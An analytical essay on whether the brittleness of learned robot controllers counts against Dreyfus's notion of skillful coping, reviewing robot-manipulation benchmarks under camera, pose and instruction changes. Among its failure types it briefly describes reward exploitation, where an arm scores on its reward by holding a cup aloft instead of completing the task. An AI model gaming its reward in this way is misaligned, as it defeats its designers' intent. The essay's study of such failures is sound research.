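# Brittleness of learned robot controllers as evidence against genuine skillful coping

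## What is skillful coping, and why might a robot's failures count against it?

Skillful coping is the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's term for practised bodily activity that responds directly to a situation, without deliberation or a mental picture of the goal. Driving home, chopping onions and returning a serve are ordinary examples. Dreyfus took much of the idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), and used it to argue against the view that intelligent action starts with reasoning about what to do. Engineers now build robots that learn their movements from data, and some fold laundry or make espresso so fluently that they seem to fit Dreyfus's description. But these robots can also be brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply under changes that seem small or irrelevant to the task. This brittleness has become a reason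 to doubt that fluent robots cope in Dreyfus's sense.

### Dreyfus's account of coping

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, argues that neither learning nor skillful action requires representations in the mind or brain. He starts with an adult who learns a skill from an instructor, and he divides the progress into five stages. For a driver they run as follows:

1. The novice applies rules to features that anyone can recognise, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour.
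2. The advanced beginner also goes by things that only examples can teach, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. The competent driver chooses a plan, which settles what to attend to and what to ignore, and feels responsible for the result.
4. The proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet curve, but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. The expert sees what the curve requires and does it, without comparing alternatives.

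Experts tell situations apart more finely than proficient performers do. Two curves that call for the same plan may call for different pressure on the brake, and the expert responds to the difference. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, and he thinks driving probably involves a similar number. By this stage, the expert no longer relies on the rules of the early stages. White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, retells one of Dreyfus's favourite cases, in which Air Force psychologists tracked the eyes of instructor pilots during simulated flight. The instructors taught a fixed order for scanning the instruments and believed that they followed it, but their eye movements followed no evident rule.

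On this account, past experience changes how things look to the expert, rather than serving as a stock of memories to consult. In White's example, a knife on the counter shows up as something for chopping when a person is about to cook, and as something to put away when the same person is clearing the kitchen. When a situation calls for no single clear response, or the response turns out badly, the learner begins to distinguish situations more finely, and the next one looks different. Merleau-Ponty called this feedback loop the intentional arc.

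His other central idea is maximal grip, the body's tendency to sense a deviation from the best relation to its surroundings and move to reduce it. A gallery visitor, for example, steps back from a large painting until both the whole and its parts are clear, without working out the distance. Dreyfus's main illustration is a tennis swing. A beginner makes an effort to watch the ball and keep the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert absorbed in the game feels as if the court, the opponent and the oncoming ball are drawing her arm up and bringing the racket to the right angle, though she could not state that angle. She senses only whether she is getting closer to what the situation requires, without comparing her arm to an image of the finished stroke.

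The player who gives the clues in a game of hot and cold has to know where the object is, so it may seem mysterious that movement could home in on a goal that the mover does not represent. Dreyfus answers with a model from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who treated brain activity as a point moving over a landscape of energy peaks and valleys. Learning shapes the landscape, perception places the brain somewhere on a slope, and the activity then runs downhill towards a well-fitted movement without any representation of the goal. Whether or not brains work this way, the model makes grip definite enough to look for in a machine. A coper must in some way register being off course and tend to come back.

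Deliberation is secondary in this picture. "I only deliberate when coping is blocked," Dreyfus writes, and White notes two ways this can happen to an expert. The situation may be so unusual that no response suggests itself, or it may draw the expert equally towards several. In *A Pluralist Approach to Merleau-Pontian Cognitive Science*, Çavuş and Yoshimi describe a woman who reaches for her coffee while reading, pays the cup no attention, knocks it over, and then gives it her full attention. They also think Dreyfus separated skill from thought too sharply, since studies of expert performance suggest that the two work together, as when a knitter takes deliberate control for a difficult stitch. White similarly complains that Dreyfus undervalues the slow, deliberate practice through which experts extend what they can do. The dispute matters for any comparison with robots, because a person who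 adapts to a strange situation may be coping, thinking, or both.

### How a robot learns to place a cup

Suppose that a robot arm has to pick up a cup and put it on a saucer. A programmer could write out the steps. A learned controller, or policy, is instead a function, usually a neural network, that engineers train to turn the robot's sensor readings into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a function as

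π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ].

Iₜ stands for the camera images at moment t, ℓₜ for the instruction ("put the cup on the saucer") and qₜ for the arm's readings of its own position. The output Aₜ is a short run of movements, called a chunk. The vertical bar means "given", so the policy assigns probabilities to possible chunks given these inputs. The arm carries out a chunk, takes new readings and repeats until the task ends.

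Behavior cloning trains this function by supervised learning to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. A person steers the arm by remote control while it places the cup, perhaps fifty times, and the recording pairs each image with the movement the person made next. *HyperVLA* (2025) gives a simple measure of error, (âₜ − aₜ)², in which aₜ is the demonstrator's movement and âₜ is the network's. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the left and the network's output is 1.5, the error is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. Training adjusts the network's connections to reduce such errors across all the recordings. The error depends on how closely the network matches the demonstrator at each moment, not on where the cup ends up.

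In reinforcement learning, the arm learns from the outcomes of its own movements. The arm, often a simulated one, tries out movements, and a formula written by the designer gives a numerical reward, such as one point when the cup stands upright on the saucer. Over many trials, the training algorithm raises the probability of movements that led to more reward. This method doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the task, but someone has to define success numerically. Dreyfus noted in 2002 that the researcher defines success in reinforcement learning, whereas for an agent in the world it depends on some measure of satisfaction.

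A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers can train it by either method, starting from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google researchers made the earliest one, RT-2, in 2023. They took an existing language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it turned a picture and a prompt into numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper. Engineers hope the web training will help robots handle a wider range of objects, so that an arm that has practised only with white mugs might manage a glass teacup. But in tests of π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, Kadam and Parsa report that web data helped mainly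 with objects absent from the robot data, and that its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

Behavior cloning and other forms of imitation learning are still the main basis of large-scale robot control, according to Park and Levine's *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) likewise reports that most vision-language-action models learn by supervised training, with reinforcement learning used to fine-tune them or to run the low-level control beneath them. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning can improve performance. Kadam and Parsa describe a method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections; on its hardest tasks, which included laundry folding and box assembly, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Dreyfus noted that people, too, pick up many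 skills early in life by imitation or by trial and error.

### Networks and the problem of similarity

Dreyfus thought neural networks showed how the past could shape present action without stored memories. A trainer adjusts the connections until an input produces the right output, and afterwards similar inputs produce similar outputs. He was most hopeful about networks whose internal state carries over from one moment to the next, because he could compare that state to the expectations an expert brings to a situation. Most vision-language-action models lack such a state. According to Kadam and Parsa, they usually work from current sensor readings alone, though some newer designs keep a memory of what the cameras have recorded.

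Dreyfus worried that a network might not judge similarity as people do. Any two situations are alike in countless ways, and a network that is to learn human skills has to treat as alike the situations that people treat as alike. Suppose that in every demonstration the saucer stood at the left edge of the camera's view. The recordings then fit two policies equally well, one that carries the cup to the saucer and one that carries it to the left edge of the picture. The policies differ in practice only when someone moves the saucer or the camera. Dreyfus observed that when a network surprises its designer like this, we can say that it failed to generalize, but we can equally say that it had been using a different standard of similarity all along. The second description is more damaging to a claim of coping, because it would mean that the arm was not responding to the saucer even when it succeeded.

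He argued that people avoid the problem because their brains and bodies narrow the possibilities. Brains have built-in structure, children encounter things within reach early and often, and people find similar results satisfying. A disembodied network, with no up or down and no emotional response to failure, is therefore "at a serious disadvantage" in learning to cope in the human world.

Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, think that a robot arm's body does little to answer the objection. They call such robots weakly embodied, partly because many controllers work only with gripper positions and ignore the particular arm, and partly because the robots learn from recordings of somebody else's steering. They compare the robot to the passive kitten in an experiment that Held and Hein published in 1963. One kitten walked about, and its movements carried the passive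 kitten around on a trolley, so that both had similar visual stimulation. Later, only the kittens that had walked passed tests of visually guided behavior, such as avoiding an apparent drop. Hoffmann and Patni acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a robot's recordings can include the motor commands, which the passive kitten never had. The comparison also applies less well to reinforcement learning, where the robot tries its own actions and learns from their consequences.

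### The argument from brittleness

Abrupt failures look like confirmation of these worries, and they yield a short argument:

1. Whoever copes skillfully in a domain adjusts to situations in it that are unlike those practised.
2. Learned controllers fail under small changes.
3. So learned controllers do not cope skillfully.

Dreyfus gives good reason to accept the claim about adjustment. On his account, a present situation resembles earlier ones but never matches them exactly, so a skill that worked only on exact repeats would be useless. White mentions Merleau-Ponty's organist, who quickly adjusts to an instrument with more or fewer keyboards than usual. Accounts of skill differ on how much variation a skill has to withstand.

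The claim about failure is too broad as it stands. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that *some* vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. That tells against those models. To reach learned controllers in general, a critic would have to show that the failures come from the way such controllers learn, and that more varied training would not remove them. Critics draw their evidence from four kinds of failure:

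- Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training and those it meets in use, as when someone moves the camera and an arm that had never missed sets the cup down beside the saucer.
- Compounding error is the growth of small mistakes as each one carries the robot further from the situations it learned from, so that a slightly crooked grasp tilts the cup, the tilted cup resembles nothing in the recordings, and the next movement is worse.
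- An adversarial perturbation is a small disturbance, such as a push at a particular moment, that someone finds by deliberate search because it makes a policy fail.
- Reward exploitation is behavior that scores highly on the stated reward without doing what the designer wanted, as when a reward for lifting the cup produces an arm that holds it in the air and never puts it down.

Reward exploitation does not fit the argument well, because the arm that holds the cup in the air fails without any change in conditions. Its failure cannot support the claim about small changes, but it does raise a doubt about what the arm learned in training.

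A person whose coping is blocked notices and starts to think. Robots now have access to something like thinking. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, can direct a gripper to exact positions, although it pauses for seconds at a time between movements. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) used both a learned policy and an agent running on Astra in a simulated household contest, where a robot scores 1 for completing a task and otherwise the fraction of the task's goals that it meets. The learned policy averaged 0.392 over all 100 tasks. On 14 tasks the team used the agent instead, which averaged 0.639 where the policy averaged 0.108. This comparison favors the agent, since the team picked those tasks after the agent had beaten the policy in trials. More important for Dreyfus's argument, the designers assigned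 the tasks in advance, so nothing in the policy had to register that it was stuck. They also explored a version in which a second language model monitored the policy and Astra could step in, but they did not submit it.

How much a robot's failures prove depends on what a critic means by denying that it copes. The strongest claim is that the robot never copes, even when it succeeds. A critic who makes this claim has to explain the successes without coping, and Dreyfus's remark about similarity suggests how. If moving the camera reveals that the arm was steering towards a region of the picture, it was presumably doing the same on every successful trial. One dramatic failure would not be enough to support this claim, because the failures would have to form a pattern that points to the wrong standard of similarity. Some hold that coping is a matter of experience, the unreflective sense of "I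 can" that *The Skillful Body as a Concernful System of Possible Actions* draws from Merleau-Ponty. On that view, no behavior could settle whether a robot copes.

A critic can also argue that a robot's fluency is poor evidence of coping without denying that the robot copes. Let F be fluent performance under familiar conditions and C the hypothesis that the robot copes. Observing F multiplies the odds of C by P(F | C) / P(F | not C). If a controller that merely reproduced recorded movements would look just as smooth, these two probabilities are nearly equal, and an afternoon of faultless cup-placing barely changes the odds. A few controllers that look fluent and then collapse are enough to make this worry serious, even if some robots do cope.

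The mildest conclusion is that the robot's skill is narrow, and the arm can place cups only with this camera and on this table. Dreyfus allowed for narrow experts, and White discusses his example of a tennis player who learns by chopping at the ball and never acquires a forehand. Dreyfus would count her as an expert so long as she keeps responding fluently with the best possible chop, whether or not she wins. White finds this too generous, because a player who can only chop may respond less well to what the game requires. The arm raises the same difficulty. Its failure when the camera moves counts against it if its domain is placing cups in general. But if its domain is placing cups under one fixed camera, the failure happens outside that domain and does not show that the arm cannot cope inside it.

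## How much variation must a skill withstand?

Moving the camera takes the cup-placing arm outside its domain only if that domain is narrow, and the argument from brittleness leaves open how narrow it is. The first premise requires a skilled coper to adjust to unpractised situations, but nobody can adjust to everything. A skilled pianist should be able to adjust to a stiff keyboard but need not be able to play with a broken wrist. The premise needs an account of which changes a skilled coper must handle. Philosophers of skill have offered several, which differ on whether a policy that works only in its training setup counts as skilled.

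### Drill and training

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued, in a paper on knowing how, that people exercise intelligence directly in some practical activities as well as in theorising. This puts him close to Dreyfus, because it means a skilled act need not begin with a thought about what to do. But Ryle did not count every smooth performance as intelligent. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he pointed out that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet we call neither intelligent. Both meet a standard, but a skilled person also applies it, by being ready to correct lapses, improve on successes and learn from other people's examples.

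Ryle drew a matching contrast between drill and training. Drill uses repetition to produce habits, in which "one performance is a replica of its predecessors". Training uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment, so that earlier performances modify later ones.

Behavior cloning looks much like drill, since it works by reducing the difference between the network's movements and the demonstrator's. The likeness is imperfect, because a cloned policy may still reach suitably for a cup two centimetres from any recorded position, and that reach replicates none of the demonstrations. A more serious shortfall, by Ryle's standard, is that the network's connections normally stay fixed once training ends, so an arm that drops a cup on Tuesday will reach in the same way on Wednesday. Kadam and Parsa describe a method that learns from the robot's own attempts and from expert corrections.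 It comes closer to what Ryle meant by training, at least while the learning continues.

Ryle does not specify how much variation a skill must withstand, and he does not need to, because he treats changed conditions as evidence. They produce the lapses that a skilled agent would correct. A policy that fails outside its training setup therefore looks like a product of drill, but succeeding everywhere would not be enough to pass his test, just as keeping perfect time in a furnace would not make a clock skilled. Ryle's contrast between drill and skill may also be too sharp. Some writers on embodied cognition object that even human habits are too flexible to be mere automatisms.

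### Success across a range of circumstances

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd offers a more measurable standard in *The contours of control* (2013). He describes a hopeless batter, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie did what he intended, but he had very little control over it. Shepherd suggests measuring his control by holding the intention fixed and varying everything else. The ball might arrive one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or Frankie's muscles might be slightly more tired. His degree of control is the rate at which he would succeed across a large and well-selected set of such circumstances.

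The rate depends on how strictly we define success. In another of Shepherd's examples, Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye and hits it 11 times, but 46 land within one inch of it and 82 within five inches. The rate also depends on what varies. Shepherd calls control narrow when the agent's surroundings stay constant and only the agent's own condition changes, through tiredness or wandering attention, and wide when the surroundings change too. A professional throws well in most places and with most darts, but an amateur may throw well only in his own pub with his own darts.

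If the cup-placing arm fails when someone moves the saucer, it can be described as having narrow control without wide control. A moved camera is harder to classify, because the arm sees through it. Shepherd counts an agent's perceptual states and physical constitution as part of the agent, and he would extend the constitution to relevant tools. If the camera is part of the robot in this way, an arm that fails when its camera slips is deficient even in narrow control.

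In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) says a well-selected set of circumstances should be large enough that further cases would barely change the result, with a clear statement of which factors vary and by how much. Beyond that, the choice of set depends partly on the agent and its plan, and partly on the chooser's theoretical interests. He denies that any one set reveals an agent's basic level of control. If someone succeeds at a rate of 0.8 in one set, 0.7 in another and 0.26 in a third, an average would hide the reasons for the differences. He compares control to a "multi-dimensional histogram", a chart of success rates under many combinations of conditions. For a policy that works only in its training setup, the chart would have one tall bar surrounded by short ones, which would be informative but would not establish whether the policy is skilled.

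Whether a success counts as luck also depends on the choice of circumstances. On Shepherd's 2013 account, a success is properly the agent's own if it comes about in the way that normally produces the agent's successes across some well-selected set of circumstances. The arm learned to carry the cup to the left edge of the picture, where the saucer always stood. If the set includes only situations in which the saucer stays there, steering towards the edge is the normal route to success, so the success isn't luck. If the saucer may stand anywhere on the table, the same movement succeeds only when the saucer happens to be in the right place, which makes the arm look more like Frankie.

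Shepherd's account also requires a plan, meaning a state that represents a goal and helps to bring it about. Dreyfus denies that expert coping needs one. Shepherd comes closer to Dreyfus by allowing plans to be images or motor representations. The disagreement also matters less for testing robots, because Shepherd accepts that engineers can speak of control in systems that are not agents, and we can count an arm's successes across circumstances without deciding whether the arm represents a goal.

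In her review *The Shape of Agency by Joshua Shepherd*, Pavese objects that whether an agent has control should not depend on whether a theorist happens to choose circumstances well. She suggests saying instead that an agent has a certain degree of control *with respect to* a particular well-selected set of circumstances. This seems right, but it means that the question "does the arm have control?" is incomplete until someone specifies the set.

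Pavese also doubts that a high success rate is enough. Suppose Alvin buys a lottery ticket to please his father-in-law and hopes to lose. He would lose in nearly every circumstance, and his plan helps cause the loss, yet he has no control over the draw. Shepherd is willing to accept some odd results of this kind, but Pavese is not. She also thinks his account of skill leaves out the capacity for novel behavior that separates skilled agents from highly reliable automata. Her evidence comes from tests in which people must do a familiar job with an unfamiliar tool, such as turning a screw with a coin. According to the leading theories, people manage this by generalizing from what they know about how tools work. Shepherd could include coins among the circumstances in which people succeed, but Pavese thinks he could not explain why they succeed.

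Dreyfus would probably reject her explanation, since he thinks expert responses do not rest on such general knowledge. He could still accept the test. An arm that places its practice mug 99 times out of 100 but cannot place a teacup would do badly on it, whichever explanation of human success is right.

### Suitable conditions

Ernest Sosa's account of competence is more favorable to specialists. Gómez Alonso (2021) explains in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* that Sosa divides a complete competence into seat, shape and situation. For a driver, the seat is the competence in her brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps while asleep. To be in shape, she must be awake and sober. Her situation includes the road surface and the light. If she skids on an icy road, the situation was unsuitable, so the skid does not show that she lacks skill. By the same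 reasoning, a policy that works only in its training setup might have a real competence that it cannot show in other setups.

This defence becomes worthless if every condition that produces a failure counts as unsuitable. Frankie would then be a flawless batter, because only the conditions in which he hits the ball would count as suitable. We need a reason for calling a condition unsuitable other than the agent's failure in it. Ice can excuse a driver because it reduces the grip of anybody's tyres and most people do most of their driving without it, although the excuse is weaker in a town where the roads freeze every winter. A dark room or a greasy gripper would excuse the arm in a similar way. A saucer standing ten centimetres to the right is a much weaker excuse for a miss, because people move saucers constantly and the new position makes the placement no more difficult for an arm that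 can reach it.

Good drivers also respond to ice by slowing down or staying at home, and ice is less of an excuse for a skid if the driver took no account of it. Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, makes a similar demand of someone deciding whether to answer a question. She should assess her skill, her shape and her situation, and withhold judgment if they are not good enough. The assessment can be quick and subconscious, so it need not interrupt the flow of activity as Dreyfus thought deliberation does. Sosa is writing about judgment rather than bodily skill, and he says that much everyday knowledge needs no reflective check, but the comparison with driving is still useful. A policy of the kind described earlier turns any set of sensor readings into movements, including readings from a scene it has no competence to handle. Unless its designers add a way to slow or stop,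 it cannot respond to poor conditions as a good driver does.

### Which changes are small?

These standards all rely on people being able to recognise a situation as a variation on a familiar one. Dreyfus's puzzle about generalization casts doubt on whether a network groups situations as its designer does. He notes that designers usually have a particular definition of a type in mind, and count the network as generalizing when its answers match that definition. An unexpected answer does not match the definition, but it does not show whether the network failed to generalize or was generalizing from a different similarity all along.

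Further tests can help decide whether the arm failed to generalize or generalized by a different similarity. Suppose someone moves the saucer to the right in twenty trials, and in nineteen of them the arm sets the cup down exactly where the saucer used to be. The arm is evidently following something stable, so it makes sense to say that it generalized by a different similarity. If the cups land all over the table, it is more natural to say that the arm failed to generalize. But in the first case, the saucer's old position was both at the left edge of the camera image and a fixed distance from the robot's base, so we can't tell from the nineteen trials which of these the arm was following. Moving the camera would separate the two, but other features would still coincide. Because any two situations are alike in indefinitely many ways, no finite number of trials can rule out every other explanation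 of what the arm is following.

People also learn from finite experience, so the puzzle extends to why they group situations in roughly the same way. Part of Dreyfus's answer is that perceivers see a scene directly as a poor version of something, and already sense what a better version would be like, rather than searching their memories for the closest match. He calls this sensitivity to deviation maximal grip, and it operates in recognition as well as in movement.

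The rest of Dreyfus's answer is that shared brains, bodies and satisfactions narrow the ways people can generalize. The brain's built-in structure supplies certain perceptual constancies before any learning, so a plate seen from the side still looks round. The ways a hand can reach and grip nearby things also create shared similarities. A red mug and a blue one belong together because the hand grips them the same way. In supervised learning, by contrast, the trainer chooses the network's examples and their order. Dreyfus suggests that the constraints people share may be enough to explain why they generalize alike.

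If he is right, a disembodied network is unlikely to learn by itself which things humans treat as similar. A robot arm is somewhat better placed, because it has a gripper and a limited reach, and some objects are easier for it to hold than others. Whether those facts influence what it learns depends on how it is trained. A recording of a person steering reflects that person's sense of what matters but doesn't show why it matters.

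Dreyfus explains why people agree about what is similar, but he does not show that an agent could cope only by relying on those similarities. He is careful to say that our world favors those who share our form of life, and that disembodied creatures end up "looking to us hopelessly stupid". The definition of brittleness also depends on human judgment, because it concerns changes that seem small to people. Shifting a camera by five centimetres seems trivial to someone whose head moves all day, but it alters almost every pixel the policy receives. To some extent, then, a test of brittleness measures how far the similarities a robot relies on differ from ours.

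This is reasonable to measure for cups and saucers. People made saucers for human purposes, and a cup on the bare table has missed its saucer by any standard. A critic can fairly conclude that the arm does not cope with placing a cup on a saucer when the saucer moves. The critic would need another argument to conclude that no system with unfamiliar ways of grouping situations could cope with any task.

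### Choosing the weights

Suppose that everyone has agreed on which conditions to test. They may still disagree about how much each one should count. Take two imaginary robots. Agent A succeeds 97% of the time in practised conditions and 50% of the time in changed ones. Agent B succeeds 80% and 75% of the time. Let *w* be the weight given to practised conditions, between 0 and 1, so that each agent's overall score is

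score = *w* × (practised success rate) + (1 − *w*) × (changed success rate).

| Weight on practised conditions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92.3 | 79.5 |
| 0.6 | 78.2 | 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 64.1 | 76.5 |

At a weight of 0.9, A's score is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 50 = 92.3, well above B's. At 0.3 the order reverses. The scores are equal when 50 + 47*w* = 75 + 5*w*, at a weight of about 0.595. The robots are the same in every row of the table, so we can't use the numbers to decide which one is more skilled until someone has chosen a weight.

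Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of weight. A loses 47 percentage points when conditions change and B loses 5, so A is more brittle. But a small loss doesn't prove skill, since a robot that succeeded 5% of the time in all conditions would lose nothing. If B had scored 98% in practised conditions as well as 75% in changed ones, it would beat A at every weight.

The robot's owner can choose by weighting each condition by how often it will occur. In a factory where the camera is bolted down and the saucers arrive on a fixed track, practised conditions might make up 99% of the work, and A is the better purchase. In a household, B probably is. This weighting measures how useful a robot is, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the robot copes, because the same arm with the same network would become a coper, or stop being one, when its owner moved it to another building.

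We also cannot leave the choice of weights to either side of the philosophical dispute. A designer could make success nearly certain by counting only the training setup, and a critic could make failure nearly certain by finding the conditions in which the arm fails and giving them most of the weight. Both would be assuming what they were supposed to show. Dreyfus's account rules out a weight of 1 on exact repetitions, since he holds that a present situation never exactly matches an earlier one, but it gives no reason to prefer a weight of 0.3 to one of 0.6.

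A better guide is the activity as it existed before anyone built the robot. Shepherd's 2021 book describes skills as belonging to action domains, such as basketball or surgery, each with ideals of success and usually with restrictions on the circumstances that can arise. In professional basketball, making 38% of three-point shots is good because the figure includes shots taken while tired and closely defended in front of a shouting crowd. A player could not improve his standing by insisting that only shots in an empty gym should count. Placing cups is a less formal activity, but people who do it expect the positions of saucers and the shapes of cups to vary, and they do not expect to work in the dark. A tester could use these expectations to write down a range of conditions before seeing any results, and use the same range for every agent.

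This removes the most blatant ways of begging the question but leaves some room for dispute. Shepherd says that action domains are fluid and that people often disagree about their central goals. Human activities also developed around human bodies, so the ordinary range of conditions may include changes that people find easy for reasons unrelated to skill. Anyone who reports a single success rate across several changed conditions also gives each condition a weight, if only by deciding how many trials to run in each. A's 50% could mean that it succeeds half the time under every change, or that it always succeeds in new lighting and always fails when the camera moves, in a test with equal numbers of each. In the second case, A has a specific defect that the average conceals.

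## What happens to learned controllers when conditions change?

The most informative tests of learned controllers change one condition at a time and score each change separately. Three research groups have built such tests on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm attempts 40 manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best publicly available vision-language-action models succeed in 93–98% of standard LIBERO episodes. Standard episodes keep the camera, the lighting and the arm's starting pose much as they were in training, so these scores provide little evidence of how the models perform when any of those conditions changes.

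### Cameras and starting positions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives the average drop in success rate across all ten, in percentage points, followed by the success rates of two of them.

| Change | Average loss (points) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
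| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Blur and other image noise | 40 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Layout of objects | 30 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Background textures | 23 | 92.4 | 78.5 |

Moving the camera does so much damage because it changes which spot on the table each position in the image corresponds to, whereas a new tablecloth does not. If all the demonstrations came from one fixed camera, a cup in the middle of the image was always at the same spot on the table, and a policy could learn to go straight from image position to arm movement. After the camera turns, a cup in the middle of the image is at a different spot, so the learned movement misses it.

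A second camera, mounted on the robot's wrist, helps because it moves with the hand and keeps showing where the object is relative to the gripper. When the fixed camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43–67% of episodes.

The wrist camera gave no such protection against a new starting pose, where the version without it did slightly better. Fei and colleagues attribute these failures to poor learning of how the arm's position affects its movements. Demonstrations that all start from one pose probably also start with much the same movement. A policy can learn to repeat that movement whatever the starting pose, which takes the arm to the wrong place when the pose changes.

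Fei and colleagues also split the layout changes into two kinds. For five of the models, extra objects on the table made little difference, but moving the target caused a large drop in success. They conclude that the models had learned where targets stood instead of what they were. This is the same problem the cup-placing arm had with the saucer, but in real policies. The drop doesn't quite establish their conclusion, though, because it doesn't show where the robot arm went instead.

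### Instructions that make little difference

The small effect of rewording could mean that the policy understands the instruction, as a person understands "pick up the soup" in several phrasings, or that it ignores the words. To separate these explanations, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of ten tasks and fell substantially only on the group with the longest tasks.

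A further test kept the scene but changed the goal, so that an instruction to pick up the alphabet soup became one to pick up the tomato sauce. Success dropped nearly to zero, and in individual episodes the arm still tended to go for the original object.

This result is more damaging than the low scores after a camera moves. The arm seems to have been following the scene all along, so a critic can say that it wasn't responding to the request even when it succeeded at the original task.

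A later result complicates the claim that such models ignore language. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added competing content to the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.4% of its undisturbed level, compared with about 65% under paraphrases, vague wording and typing errors. The added words could not have had this effect if language had no influence on the arm. The two groups may have run different trained versions of the model, but their results are compatible either way, because text can disrupt a policy's movements without reliably determining which object it picks up.

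### How large does a change have to be?

The argument from brittleness concerns *small* changes, so the size of each change matters as much as its kind. Cui and colleagues kept the LIBERO tasks the same but introduced eleven hardware faults in the robot, including a twisted camera, worn gripper pads and commands that the arm carries out too strongly or weakly. Each fault came in five severities, from everyday drift to a markedly different setup. For example, they twisted the fixed camera by between 2 and 25 degrees.

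For the eight models that ran on every task, average success started at 0.932 and then went as follows:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.914 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.591 | 0.509 |

The mildest faults lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. On average, these models lose performance steadily as conditions move away from training, rather than collapsing at the slightest change, and only the more severe faults bring them close to failing half the time. The losses were larger on long tasks, which give small errors more time to build up.

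Cui and colleagues also checked that every condition was passable by confirming that either one of the models or a controller with information about the fault had succeeded in it. This answers part of the worry about unsuitable conditions, because no fault made the task impossible. But knowing the fault in advance is a considerable advantage, which the policies didn't have.

Some faults leave the camera images unchanged. Miscalibration, for example, rotates every command slightly, so the arm moves a few degrees off the intended direction. Most of the models output small displacements, such as "five centimetres to the left", and their errors can accumulate. One model, X-VLA, instead outputs the pose that the gripper should reach. It averaged 0.968 under miscalibration, compared with 0.976 without it. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining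 distance.

This is the closest these tests come to maximal grip, since the arm repeatedly reduces a deviation. But it works by specifying where the gripper should end up, which Dreyfus thought a coper didn't need to represent. X-VLA was also among the weakest models when the camera moved, averaging 0.295, so tolerance of one fault evidently doesn't amount to a general ability to recover.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader test, with seven models and 22 disturbances at three severities. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 39.7% to 62.7% with them. π0.5 had the highest rate in both conditions. Its rate fell from 97.0% to 62.7%, about 65% of the original.

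These figures depend heavily on the choice of disturbances. Ten of the 22 affect vision and only two affect the physical scene, where the models held up best. Blocking the camera's view did the most harm, and it would hamper a person too. Each episode also ended after 220 steps, so an arm that recovered slowly counted as a failure.

Under the strongest motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 2.2% of its undisturbed success rate and π0.5 kept 0.5%, but TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every strength. All three controllers learned from data, so learning from data alone cannot explain why the first two collapsed. Success without disturbances was a fair guide to success with them, since the two best and the two worst models were the same in both conditions. But it missed some large differences among the models in between. Without disturbances, AVA-VLA scored 95% and CogACT 94%, but with them CogACT was almost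 nine points ahead.

The benchmarks also give conflicting results. Cui and colleagues added errors of up to five centimetres to the hand position reported to the policy, and success did not change, apparently because the models located the arm by sight. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the reported hand position, the models kept only 39% of their success on average. Both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the results probably differ because of the size of the noise or how the groups added it. This conflict is a good reason not to treat any one benchmark's score as a property of the model.

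### How shortcuts form

Many of these failures fit a pattern called shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in training but does not make it right. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, explain how successful demonstrations produce shortcuts in robots:

1. A person steers the gripper towards the object named in the instruction, so that object soon fills the view of the wrist camera.
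2. In the recordings, "go to whatever fills the view" and "go to the named object" now prescribe the same movement.
3. Behavior cloning penalises only the difference between the network's movement and the demonstrator's, so it gives the network no reason to prefer the second rule.
4. The visual cue is easier to extract, and the network may come to depend on it.
5. In use, some other object happens to be near the camera, and the arm goes to that.

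They put the point in terms of information. Let *d* be the decision, *e* the evidence that ought to settle it and *s* the shortcut. Then

I(d; e | s) = I(d; e) − R.

I(d; e) is the information, in bits, that the evidence gives about the decision, and R is the part the shortcut already supplies. The left side is the information the evidence adds for a network that already uses the shortcut.

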